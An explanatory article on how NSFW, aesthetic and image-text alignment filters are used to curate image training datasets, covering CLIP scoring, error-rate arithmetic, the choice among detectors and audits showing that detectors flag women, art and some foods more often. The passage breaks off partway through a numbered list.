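# NSFW and image-text alignment filters in dataset curation: error rates, thresholds and skewed data

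## What the filters do and how their errors are counted

Most image datasets for machine learning start with far more images than people could check by hand. Developers scrape billions of captioned pictures from the web, or generate pictures from written prompts, and then use automatic filters to select which ones to keep. An NSFW ("not safe for work") filter discards images that look sexual, and sometimes ones that look violent or otherwise offensive. An image-text alignment filter discards images that do not match their captions. Other filters discard images that people would probably find ugly. Developers use the remaining images to train text-to-image models, which turn a description into a picture, and models that recognise what a picture contains.

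In each of these filters, a model scores every image and a program removes those on the wrong side of a threshold. *HiDream-O1-Image* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, the data pipeline for an image generator from the company HiDream.ai. The team gathered images from public web collections and licensed sources, then removed near-duplicates, which made up about 20% of the pool. Next, an NSFW classifier removed potentially inappropriate images, an aesthetic model removed unattractive ones, and further checks screened for watermarks, poor technical quality and heavy compression. The NSFW, aesthetic and watermark models are free public tools from LAION, a non-profit that also released some of the largest open image collections, so any systematic error in these tools can affect many datasets. The description of the filters doesn't include thresholds or the number of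 images each filter removed.

*Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) cut roughly 10 billion image-text pairs to 1.3 billion. Its NSFW limit stayed at 0.1 through every training stage, while the minimum aesthetic score rose from 4.5 to 6.5. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) cut 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million. In its two largest sources, a minimum resolution and a minimum aesthetic score together left about 91 million of some 2.85 billion images, or 3%. The safety filters later removed only 2.1% of the merged pool. Both teams also added generated images and filtered them for NSFW content.

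### CLIP and cosine similarity

Many scorers are built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network takes an image and the other takes a text. Both output a vector, or list of numbers, of the same length, so images and texts can be treated as points in the same space.

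Each training batch of N image-text pairs allows N² possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only N are correct. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in more similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs in less similar ones. After enough batches, the vector for a photograph of a dog on a beach is close to the vector for the words "a dog on a beach".

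Cosine similarity measures how near. For an image vector u and a text vector v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where the dot product u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. CLIP first scales every vector to length 1, and then, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out, the dot product is already the cosine similarity. With vectors of only two numbers, an image at (0.6, 0.8) and a caption at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The same image scores 0 with a caption at (0.8, −0.6).

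Real thresholds are much lower than in that example. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of CLIP filtering, lists 0.3 for the dataset LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. A threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which CLIP model produced the scores. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, kept the best-scoring 30% of its pool rather than setting a fixed threshold. The resulting cutoff was 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another, so a score of 0.26 would fail with the first and pass with the second.

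CLIP vectors can also be the input to scorers that don't use captions, such as LAION's NSFW detector, which is part of the HiDream pipeline. If CLIP represents some kind of image poorly, several filters may misjudge the same images.

### Acceptable, matching, or liked

A filter may check whether an image is acceptable, whether it matches its text, or whether people would like it. An image can pass some of these checks and fail another. A fine landscape photograph captioned with a camera file name fails only on the text, while a blurred phone picture with an exact caption fails only on looks. A pornographic photograph with an accurate caption may pass everything except the NSFW detector. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, therefore runs separate filters. In the first training stage, the NSFW filter is fourth of eight and a CLIP filter is seventh. The team adds the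 aesthetic filter only when training reaches higher resolutions.

An NSFW threshold that looks strict can still keep most of a pool. The experiments in *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used only images with a LAION NSFW score below 0.2, and over 90% of the LAION-Pop collection met that condition. Detectors differ in design and threshold. Aubin and colleagues ran three and removed an image if any one of them flagged it, accepting the loss of some harmless images in order to miss fewer NSFW ones.

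Filters based on text-match scores such as CLIPScore, which derives from CLIP's cosine similarity, work in the opposite direction and remove images with low scores. The pipeline in *BlendFusion* (2026), which renders synthetic training images, has an optional step of this kind. Its developers say a low score usually means either that the caption does not fit or that the image is hard to describe reliably. Only the first is a fault in the pair, but the score does not distinguish between them.

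Aesthetic and preference scores both estimate whether people would like an image. Aesthetic scores ignore the prompt, while preference scores come from models that predict which image people would choose for a given prompt. *CRAFT* (2026) had a language model rewrite 10,000 prompts, generated images for all versions and filtered the results with two preference scores and an aesthetic score. However, *Fine-T2I* (2026) found that two well-known preference models, HPSv2 and HPSv3, often missed small mismatches between prompt and image. It kept generated images with an aesthetic score above 5.5 and then had a vision-language model, which reads images and text together, check each against its prompt. This filtering removed about 70% of the pairs. *WeLM-Image* (2026) excluded sexually explicit images outright but used its aesthetic score as a continuous signal for mixing training data, not as a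 cutoff.

### Error rates on 1,000 images

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 images, a careful human judge would call 50 NSFW. A detector scores every image, and the curator discards the ones it flags.

| | Flagged and discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of NSFW images in the unfiltered pool, here 50/1,000, or 5%. A "positive" is an image the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images it flags, here 95/950, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of NSFW images it misses, here 5/50, or 10%. Recall is the share of NSFW images it catches, here 45/50, or 90%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.

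Precision is the share of flagged images that are NSFW, here 45/140, or 32%. About two thirds of the discarded images were therefore acceptable, even though the detector correctly classified nine in ten images of each kind. This happened because acceptable images outnumber NSFW ones by nineteen to one in this pool, so the tenth of acceptable images that were wrongly flagged outnumbered the NSFW images that were caught.

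The pass rate is the share of images that the filter keeps, which is 860/1,000, or 86%, for the whole pool. It is the easiest figure to report because it needs no human judge, but it doesn't show whether the filter was right. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for instance, lists pass rates of about 34% and then about 20% for its image-quality filter as training advances. Curators can also compare the pass rates of any groups within the pool, such as photographs of older women or paintings.

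These figures depend heavily on how people collect the labels. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts and images from users of the generator Stable Diffusion, reports a precision of 0.315 and a recall of 0.9722 for its image NSFW detector. Flagged images were rare, so the team deliberately over-sampled them for hand-labelling, which left the unflagged images, where misses occur, under-represented. Correcting for the sampling lowered recall to 0.3037. The effect is smaller in the invented pool, where someone who labels all 140 discarded images but only 140 of the 860 kept ones will find about one of the five misses and conclude that recall is 98%.

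### "Good" depends on the purpose

The same table works for a text-match or preference filter if the rows are relabeled "good" and "bad". The errors are then good images that the filter rejects and bad images that it keeps. People disagree about the edges of "NSFW", but they can write a definition and label images by it, whereas whether a training image is "good" depends on what it is used for. Hong and colleagues object that the LAION and DataComp teams justified CLIP filtering by chosen performance measures, such as the resulting model's accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, and that this choice is then treated as a neutral standard of quality.

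The *Mage-Flow* filters discard any picture in which text covers more than 30% of the area or appears in more than five regions, so rejecting a crowded poster is correct under their rules. The same rejection would be an error for the developer MOSI.AI (2026), which wanted a generator for posters and infographics. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* describes its test of an additional filter on size, shape, brightness, saturation, watermarks and similar properties, which kept 43.35% of about 1.18 billion records. An early model trained on the filtered data scored 0.1180 for rendering text, against 0.5243 for the same model trained without the extra filter. Its score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, barely changed. The comparison used one training run per condition and does not isolate which criterion caused the drop. MOSI.AI removed the filter and had the captions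 mention flaws such as watermarks instead.

### Why the errors are silent

Wrongly discarded images are harder for outsiders to count than wrongly kept ones. The five NSFW images that the invented filter missed are still in the dataset, where a user may come across them and complain. But nobody who downloads the dataset can count the 95 acceptable images the filter discarded, because curators usually delete what they reject or leave it out of the release. Aubin and colleagues do not redistribute removed images, so an outsider would have to return to the original sources to find them, and repeat the filtering without the team's full code or its in-house detector.

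Inspecting the images that pass the filter does not help much. In the invented pool, 855 of the 860 are acceptable, and a random sample of 100 would contain no NSFW images slightly more than half the time. The dataset looks clean because the filter has removed nearly all the NSFW images, but it has also removed many acceptable ones. Suppose that 100 of the original 1,000 images were paintings and that the detector flagged 40 of them. Paintings would then have a pass rate of 60%, compared with 89% for everything else, and their share of the dataset would drop from 10% to 7%, which no single remaining image would reveal.

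Checks of finished datasets tend to look for harmful images that the filters missed. The MONET team took a few known NSFW images, inspected the 100 nearest neighbours among the images that had passed the filters, and found nothing else harmful. They also looked at rejected images just beyond one detector's threshold and found mostly mild or harmless pictures, often nude sculptures and paintings, but did not estimate how many there were.

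In generated datasets, the loss can be even harder to notice because the curator can make more images to replace those removed. For *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) used Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of textures such as "paisley" or "honeycombed". The generator's built-in safety filter uses CLIP similarity to compare each image with a hidden list of NSFW terms, and replaces any image that scores too high with a black square. It flagged up to 60% of the initial images. Hoak and McDaniel turned off the replacement, looked at the flagged images and found no explicit content. They still excluded those images for ethical reasons, and generated new ones until every prompt had five that passed, for a total of 483,840 images. The final count therefore showed no gap, but the replacements probably tilted the dataset towards rougher and brighter textures, because the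 flagged ones had tended to be smoother and more muted in colour.

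## Choosing an NSFW image detector

The safety filter that flagged so many of Hoak and McDaniel's textures is one of several kinds of NSFW detector in common use. They differ in their training data, their output and what they count as NSFW, so two detectors can disagree about an image even when both work as designed. *Haste Makes Waste?* tested two detectors on images generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, five for each of 1,000 explicit prompts. NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, flagged 24% of the images, and the Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 54%. The two ranked five generators in almost the same order, so either would work for comparing generators. But a curator filtering a dataset would have lost more than twice as many images with the safety checker than with NudeNet.

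### Classifiers that score the whole image

Many older detectors are convolutional networks. A convolutional network passes small grids of learned weights over the image, and each grid responds strongly wherever its pattern occurs. The first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes such as limbs or faces. The last layer produces one number z for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

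pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

One well-known open-source detector, available in JavaScript as NSFWJS, has five classes: drawings, hentai (pornographic drawings), neutral, porn, and "sexy" (revealing but not pornographic pictures). Many of the training images came from internet forums devoted to one kind of picture, so an image's label often reflects the forum it came from rather than a person's judgement of the image.

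The curator still has to turn five probabilities into a decision. Adding the porn and hentai probabilities gives one score, and including "sexy" makes the filter much stricter. No class covers violence or hateful symbols. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the detector has to put a photograph of a wounded soldier in one of the five classes, most likely neutral.

Newer classifiers tend to be vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector and update each vector using all the others before a final layer assigns the class. A popular free detector from Falconsai is a Google vision transformer that the company trained further on about 80,000 images. It shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, splits it into 196 patches and outputs probabilities for two labels, "normal" and "nsfw". The training images are private, so a curator has to test the detector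 to learn which kinds of images it labels "nsfw".

The image company Freepik offers a vision transformer, trained on about 100,000 images with machine-made labels, that sorts images into four levels: neutral, low, medium and high. The levels mostly grade sexual content, so a curator can keep swimwear while discarding pornography. Users often reduce the levels to a yes or no, and the result depends on the rule they use. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used a classifier with the same four levels and counted an image as NSFW whenever the most probable level was not neutral. An image that gets 0.40 for neutral, 0.25 for low, 0.20 for medium and 0.15 for high counts as safe under that rule, even though the other three levels add up to 0.60. A curator who wants to remove only medium and high would compare their sum, 0.35, with a threshold.

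### Detectors that start from CLIP

LAION's detector is a small network that turns the 768 numbers of an image's CLIP vector into one score between 0 (safe) and 1 (NSFW). NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, the documentation for the version in its data-preparation software NeMo Curator, gives the network's size as about 20 megabytes. The software discards images that score above 0.5 unless the user changes the threshold, and NVIDIA advises looking through a sample of scores first. Many curators already compute CLIP vectors to find near-duplicates or check captions, and the detector can reuse them without opening the images again.

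LAION trained the small network on labelled images from roughly the same five classes as NSFWJS, so a high score mostly indicates sexual content. LAION used a separate tool, Q16, to tag violent and other disturbing images in LAION-5B. A curator also cannot tell from a score of 0.7 whether an image contains nudity, a suggestive pose or something that is merely close to such pictures in CLIP's vector space.

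The Stable Diffusion safety checker also starts from a CLIP vector, but it has no classifier trained on labelled NSFW images. Its developers chose 17 concepts, converted them to vectors with CLIP's text network and gave each one its own threshold. The checker computes the cosine similarity between the image and every concept, and flags the image if any similarity exceeds its threshold. If the image matches any of three further vectors, the checker becomes stricter by adding 0.01 to all 17 similarities. An image with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200 would normally pass, but with the addition it reaches 0.205 and is flagged.

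The developers published the vectors without the words behind them. In 2022, Javier Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP and looking for matching vectors. All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three extra ones described young children. The checker therefore has no concept for blood, weapons or swastikas, and a user cannot add one without editing the code. By default it outputs only a yes or no, but it also computes the similarities, which a curator with some programming skill can extract.

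CLIP vectors can support a wider definition of NSFW. The multi-headed safety classifier (MHSC) from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) has a separate small network for each theme, including violence, disturbing images and hate. Each network needs its own labelled examples.

### NudeNet and exposed body parts

NudeNet is an object detector that draws boxes around parts of an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. The classes include faces as well as covered and exposed body parts, so the curator has to decide which of them make an image NSFW. *Haste Makes Waste?* flagged an image if it had at least one box, with a confidence of 0.2 or more, for exposed buttocks, female breasts, female genitals, male genitals or an anus. This rule flags bare female chests but not bare male ones.

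NudeNet's developer trained an earlier version on about 160,000 automatically labelled images. NudeNet's great advantage is that people can check why it flagged an image, because a box shows which part triggered the flag. Its definition of NSFW is also the narrowest. It may miss a sexual act between mostly clothed people if no body part on its list is exposed, and it isn't designed to detect gore, hateful symbols or writing.

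### Models that apply a written policy

The detectors above have their definition of NSFW fixed in their weights or list of classes, but a vision-language model can take the definition as text. The curator writes a policy describing what to exclude, and the model processes it together with the image and outputs either words or the probability of a particular word.

LlavaGuard, from a group led by researchers in Darmstadt, rates an image as safe or unsafe, assigns it a category and gives a short written reason. Its default policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, weapons and drugs, and self-harm. The team trained it on roughly 5,000 human-labeled images. Some training examples paired an otherwise unsafe image with a relaxed policy that allowed it, to teach the model to follow the policy it was given rather than one fixed standard.

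Google's ShieldGemma 2 has 4 billion parameters. Google trained it on both photographs and generated images for three policies, covering sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. It checks whether an image violates one policy at a time, and the probability of the answer "yes" serves as a score. It has no separate policy for hateful symbols.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has 11 billion parameters and covers thirteen kinds of hazard, including hate and sexual content. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the hazards it found. Despite this broad coverage, it is an awkward choice for dataset curation, because Meta trained it to moderate conversations in which a user sends a chatbot an image with text. Meta warns in the documentation against using it to classify images alone.

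A model may not follow every change to an adjustable policy. If a curator adds "medical photographs are acceptable", they can tell whether the sentence changed the model's classifications only by testing it on medical photographs.

### Offensive words inside a harmless picture

Most of these designs handle writing inside images poorly. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) prompted five image generators for pictures containing slurs, insults and sexual terms, then tested three detection methods on the results. MHSC flagged between 6% and 16% of the images, depending on the generator. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 27% to 46%, although it wasn't designed to read text. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which associates pictures with words and so responds to some writing in images.

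Text-recognition software followed by a classifier for toxic language did best, with 50% to 91%. FLUX, the generator that spelled most reliably, had the highest figure. The lower figures probably include pictures in which the word was illegible, but small spelling errors also caused the method to miss words that a person would still recognise. Some phrases are offensive only next to a particular picture. "Yellow fever" on a hospital wall names a disease, but beside a photograph of an Asian woman it may refer to a sexual preference. A text classifier that receives only the extracted words cannot distinguish the two cases.

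A curator of posters, memes or screenshots needs a text check as well as an image detector, but the text check would be wasted effort on landscape photographs.

### Testing detectors against human labels

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors before relying on one to compare how often seven image generators produce unsafe pictures. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.786, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the team compared each detector with the final labels.

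The Stable Diffusion checker matched people's judgments on 59.0% of the images, the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, on 89.2%. With a sample of 400, the margin of error is about five percentage points for the lowest figure and three for the highest, so sampling error does not explain the ranking.

Differences in definition probably explain some of it. Leng and colleagues counted sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content as unsafe, whereas the Stable Diffusion checker checks only for sexual content. It could have caught every sexual image in the sample and still scored badly. The 59.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the checker would work for a curator who wants to remove only pornography. The agreement rate also combines missed images, which leave unwanted content in the dataset, with false alarms,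 which remove acceptable images.

The team then tried another NSFW detector as a safeguard, using the Moderation API to judge the images it let through. On one set of 30 prompts, the API had rated 47.3% of the images from a generator called Bagel as unsafe. After the safeguard removed the images it flagged, the remaining unsafe images equaled 26.7% of all the original images. If the API's ratings were correct, the safeguard missed more than half of the unsafe images.

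A low flag rate can also mean the generator failed. For 50 prompts from the message board 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures, with black patches or fragments of text, 80% of the time. Across all seven generators, the API passed 99.4% of the garbled pictures that came from unsafe prompts. These pictures may well be safe, but few curators would want them in a dataset.

### Nudity, violence and horror

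A single agreement rate can hide large differences between kinds of content. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors separately on nudity, violence and horror. The researchers generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that others had collected because such prompts tend to produce unsafe images. Three experts labelled every image for each theme, and the majority label was final. About 42% of the images showed at least one theme. The researchers left out hate because it depends heavily on context and often has no distinctive visual form.

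NudeNet could take part only for nudity. The other three detectors covered all the themes, each in its own way:

- **VQA**, a visual question-answering model, received the image and a question asking whether it showed a list of keywords, such as "horror, distorted face, exposed bone". A probability above 0.5 for "yes" counted as a detection.
- **CLIP** compared the image with four short texts, one for each theme and the neutral text "an image", and the closest text became the label.
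- **MHSC** made a separate yes-or-no decision for each theme.

The results below are for horror, measured against the human labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 89.25% | 94.75% | 83.75% |
| CLIP | 74.57% | 48.17% | 52.56% |
| MHSC | 73.61% | 16.04% | 26.23% |

CLIP and MHSC have nearly the same accuracy, but CLIP caught three times as many of the horror images. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because most of the images were not horror. The three measures together imply that about 29% of the test images counted as horror, although the collection's description gives 21.5%. At 29%, a program that never flagged anything would be 71% accurate, only slightly worse than MHSC.

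By the same arithmetic, the false positive rate was about 13% for VQA and 3% for MHSC, so VQA's high recall came with many more false alarms. If only 10 of 1,000 images in a pool were horror, VQA at these rates would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 129 others.

CLIP's recall for violence was only 34.95%. This may be partly because it assigns one label per image, so a picture that is both violent and frightening can count for only one theme. The themes do overlap. The shares for nudity, violence and horror add up to 48.5%, but only 42.3% of images had any theme, so some must have had more than one. Blood was also hard to classify under the human definitions because it fits both violence and horror.

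An earlier version of the study included hateful and political images. VQA was the most accurate detector for every theme except hate, where MHSC benefited from rarely flagging anything, since only about 2% of the images were hateful. Chen and colleagues chose VQA for their later experiments, in part because it needs only a written description of the target and no new training images. They also found that detectors and people often disagreed about abstract or artistic pictures. VQA tended to label images with unclear faces as disturbing, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws many such faces. Photographs, or pictures from a better generator, would contain fewer, so a curator can't assume that these error rates will hold for another collection.

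A test on the curator's own images should start with a written definition of what to remove, because otherwise the labellers may apply a different policy from the detector's. The test also needs enough NSFW images to give a useful estimate of recall. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 400 would contain only about eight, and a detector that flagged nothing would still match the labels 98% of the time. Adding more images with high detector scores helps, but the curator then has to correct for the sampling, as with DiffusionDB.

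### Cost, policy and scores

The curator can then narrow the choice by cost per image, whether they can change the policy, and whether the detector gives a continuous score. A continuous score lets the curator move the threshold later without rerunning the detector.

| Kind | Cost per image | Changing the policy | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network or small vision transformer | Low | Choose among its classes or levels | One per class |
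| LAION's detector | Almost nothing if CLIP vectors exist | Needs retraining | One, from 0 to 1 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | Low | Needs changes to the code | Only by extracting the similarities |
| NudeNet | Low | Choose the body parts | One per box |
| Vision-language model | High | Rewrite the text, then test it | Probability of "yes", or only a verdict in words |
| Commercial API | No computing of one's own | Choose among the provider's categories | Usually one per category |

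Speed matters most for web-scale pools. A graphics processor running a small detector at 1,000 images a second would take about 12 days to process a billion images. At 10 images a second, a plausible speed for a large vision-language model, the same job would take more than three years, or several days on a few hundred processors. Asking the model for a written reason would slow it further, because it has to produce the text word by word. But it could process a generated dataset of 100,000 images in under three hours at 10 images a second.

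LAION's detector is therefore the natural first choice for removing pornography from billions of photographs. NudeNet suits a curator who has a precise rule about nudity and wants to see why each image failed. Classifiers with several levels are useful when the boundary lies between swimwear and explicit sex. If violence or hateful symbols matter, a vision-language model is the most flexible option, and LlavaGuard's default policy covers both. The Stable Diffusion checker has few advantages for curation beyond being free and already installed with many generators. The commercial API came closest to human judgement in the 400-image test, but it requires sending every image to another company, which may replace the model during a project.

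Curators can save compute by running a lightweight detector on every image and a more capable vision-language model only on those with middling scores, perhaps 5% of the pool. This works well for borderline nudity but fails for content that the lightweight detector was never trained to recognise. For example, a detector of sexual content may give a photograph of a lynching an NSFW score close to 0, so the vision-language model would never check it.

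## What NSFW detectors wrongly remove and wrongly keep

Detectors of sexual content can't be expected to catch a photograph of a lynching, but they also make errors in identifying sexual content, and some of these errors affect one group of people far more than another. The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, in which Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three detectors on ordinary photographs and counted how many each one flagged.

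### False positives by gender, skin tone and age

The three detectors were LAION's detector, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and a convolutional network previously used to filter the RedCaps dataset, with the same five classes as NSFWJS. The convolutional network flagged images with a "porn" score above 0.7, and LAION's detector used the same threshold.

The photographs came from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of captioned web images, and from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Other researchers had already labelled the people in them by perceived gender and skin tone and, in Conceptual Captions, by age. Leu and colleagues kept only images in which everyone had the same label, which left about 11,000 per dataset for the gender comparison. They treated all the images as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. Their control set was 11,685 images from PASS, a collection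 of images without people.

| Share of images flagged | No people | Conceptual Captions: women | Conceptual Captions: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's detector | 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's detector flagged only one image in the control set, but it flagged almost one in five photographs of women in Conceptual Captions, 28 times the rate for men. Filtering this sample with the detector would have cut the share of images showing women from 36% to 32%. NVIDIA's default threshold of 0.5 is lower than the audit's 0.7, so it would flag at least as many images. The Stable Diffusion checker had a much smaller gap between women and men in Conceptual Captions and almost none in MSCOCO.

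Some of the gap may come from the photographs. Conceptual Captions had looser collection rules than MSCOCO, and Leu and colleagues mention that some of the flagged images had a more sexual tone. If Conceptual Captions has more swimwear and modelling shots of women than of men, even a fair detector would flag more women. However, most of the flagged women were playing sports, eating, posing for a camera or doing other ordinary things. Even in MSCOCO, LAION's detector flagged women six times as often as men.

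The published figures also contain some errors. The rates for women and men in Conceptual Captions imply that LAION's detector flagged about 795 images, but the reported total is 834. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, because the rate for men would be only 1.2% even if all 39 missing images showed men. The audit also gives the convolutional network's control rate as 0.397%, but 10 flagged images out of 11,685 is 0.09%.

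All three detectors flagged images of people with lighter skin more often than images of people with darker skin. For LAION's detector, the rates were 8.4% and 1.9% in Conceptual Captions, and 2.4% and 1.2% in MSCOCO. This evidence is weaker than that on gender because images of lighter-skinned people were about eight times as common. The 1.9% represents about 20 flagged images, and the convolutional network's rate for darker skin in Conceptual Captions is based on a single flagged image. Leu and colleagues did not compare skin tones within each gender, so the gap could partly reflect a different share of women in each group.

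Age labels were available only for Conceptual Captions:

| Share of images flagged | 0–14 years | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION's detector | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

In Leu and colleagues' table, the convolutional network and the Stable Diffusion checker flagged children most often, while LAION's detector flagged people aged 15 to 29 about ten times as often as children. In the text, however, they write that LAION's detector flagged children most often and the Stable Diffusion checker flagged young people most often. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. The oldest group had only 223 images, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of slightly over 1%.

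### Faces, sausages and donuts

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of an image raised its score. For the convolutional network, they used Grad-CAM, which traces the score back to the regions that contributed most to it. For the two CLIP-based detectors, they used RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes.

In almost every picture that LAION's detector flagged, the region that contributed most to the score was a face, usually a woman's. In one photograph, it was the face of a woman standing next to a man who was showing much more skin. The few men whom the detectors flagged often had features that people associate with femininity. Exposed skin also contributed to the scores, but apparently less than faces did.

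The convolutional network also responded to hands and to people eating. It isn't clear why, but it may have linked open mouths with sexual content or responded to close-ups of faces, which are common in pictures of people eating. The Stable Diffusion checker's heatmaps mostly highlighted the food. It flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and donuts with nobody in them, and in the donut pictures the hottest area was the hole. Neither of the other detectors flagged any of the food-only pictures.

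### Whether newer detectors do better

Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, tested several newer detectors while evaluating their company's own child-safety system. They used 1,054 images from the sexual category of a benchmark that Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *UnsafeBench*, a mixture of web and AI-generated pictures with human labels. Of these, 683 were unsafe and 371 were safe. The published precision and recall imply the following error rates:

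| Detector | Unsafe images missed | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 59% | 7% |
| Freepik | 24% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 22% | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 17% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 6% | about 90% |

ShieldGemma 2 caught nearly all the images it should have because it flagged almost every image in the test. Its accuracy was 64.8%, the same as flagging all 1,054 images would give. A higher threshold on its "yes" probability might have helped, but Panchal and colleagues ran each model with its default settings.

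The safe images in this test were unusually hard to classify. Qu and colleagues had found them by searching for unsafe keywords, so many were borderline. Every detector that Panchal and colleagues tested classified about 99% of 11,685 images from PASS as safe. A curator of web photographs should therefore expect far fewer false alarms than the table suggests, but cannot tell from either test how many.

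NudeNet's false alarms are a problem for researchers who try to stop image generators from producing nudity, because they often use NudeNet to check whether they succeeded. *VisualErase* (2026) tested one such method against two kinds of attack meant to bring nudity back, and NudeNet detected nudity in 19.5% and 30.5% of cases. A stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none in the images from either attack. NudeNet had flagged men's bare torsos, fully covered people, blurred areas, suits of armour and puppets. To reduce such errors, the evaluation in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raised NudeNet's confidence threshold to 0.8, four times the value in *Haste Makes Waste?*.

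None of these tests compared pictures of women with pictures of men, and Panchal and colleagues leave an analysis by demographic group to future work. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 gender comparison on Falconsai, Freepik, LlavaGuard or ShieldGemma 2, so it is unknown whether they have the same gap. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of text filters, gives some reason to suspect that they might. It found that training-data filters and the safety models that screen conversations flagged mentions of women and transgender people too often. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of the text that a training-data filter flagged.

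The older detectors are also still in use. HiDream filtered its 2026 training data with LAION's detector. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a detector from 2018 to compare how often generated pictures of women and men were NSFW. If that detector flags harmless pictures of women more readily, some of the measured difference will be detector error.

### Nudes in art

Detectors often flag works of art, but whether this is an error depends on the curator's policy. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, counted every artistic nude as safe. They tested an older version of NudeNet that scores the whole image, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector from the dating company Bumble. The test images were 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and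 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

| | NudeNet (older version) | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored art flagged | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes flagged | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography caught | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed 28% of the pornography, so it was more permissive about nudity in general. On WikiArt, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of works showing women and 5.5% of those showing men, while Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 had no such gap. Some painters' work was also flagged much more often than others'. All three detectors flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

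The detectors mostly made different errors. Of the 143 censored works, all three flagged the same 5 and passed the same 55, but they disagreed on the other 83. Removing every image that any detector flagged would have lost 88 works, or 62%, compared with 48% for the strictest detector alone. Aubin and colleagues used this rule for MONET, and Private Detector was one of their three detectors.

### Textures and dictionary definitions

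The Stable Diffusion checker's false positive rate was far higher, at up to 60%, on the textures that Hoak and McDaniel generated. Their prompts combined 56 textures with words for style, colour and arrangement, and many of the texture names were among the words most likely to trigger the checker. Nearly every prompt containing "paisley" produced at least one flagged image in five. Flagging 60% of paisley images would be enough to produce this result, because if the checker flagged each image independently, about 99% of prompts would have at least one flagged (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99).

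After generating replacements, Hoak and McDaniel refined the 483,840 images in three steps, working within each texture class:

1. They used a Fourier transform to measure how much of each image consisted of coarse shapes and how much of fine detail. They dropped the 20% with the coarsest patterns, because these tended to show objects instead of textures.
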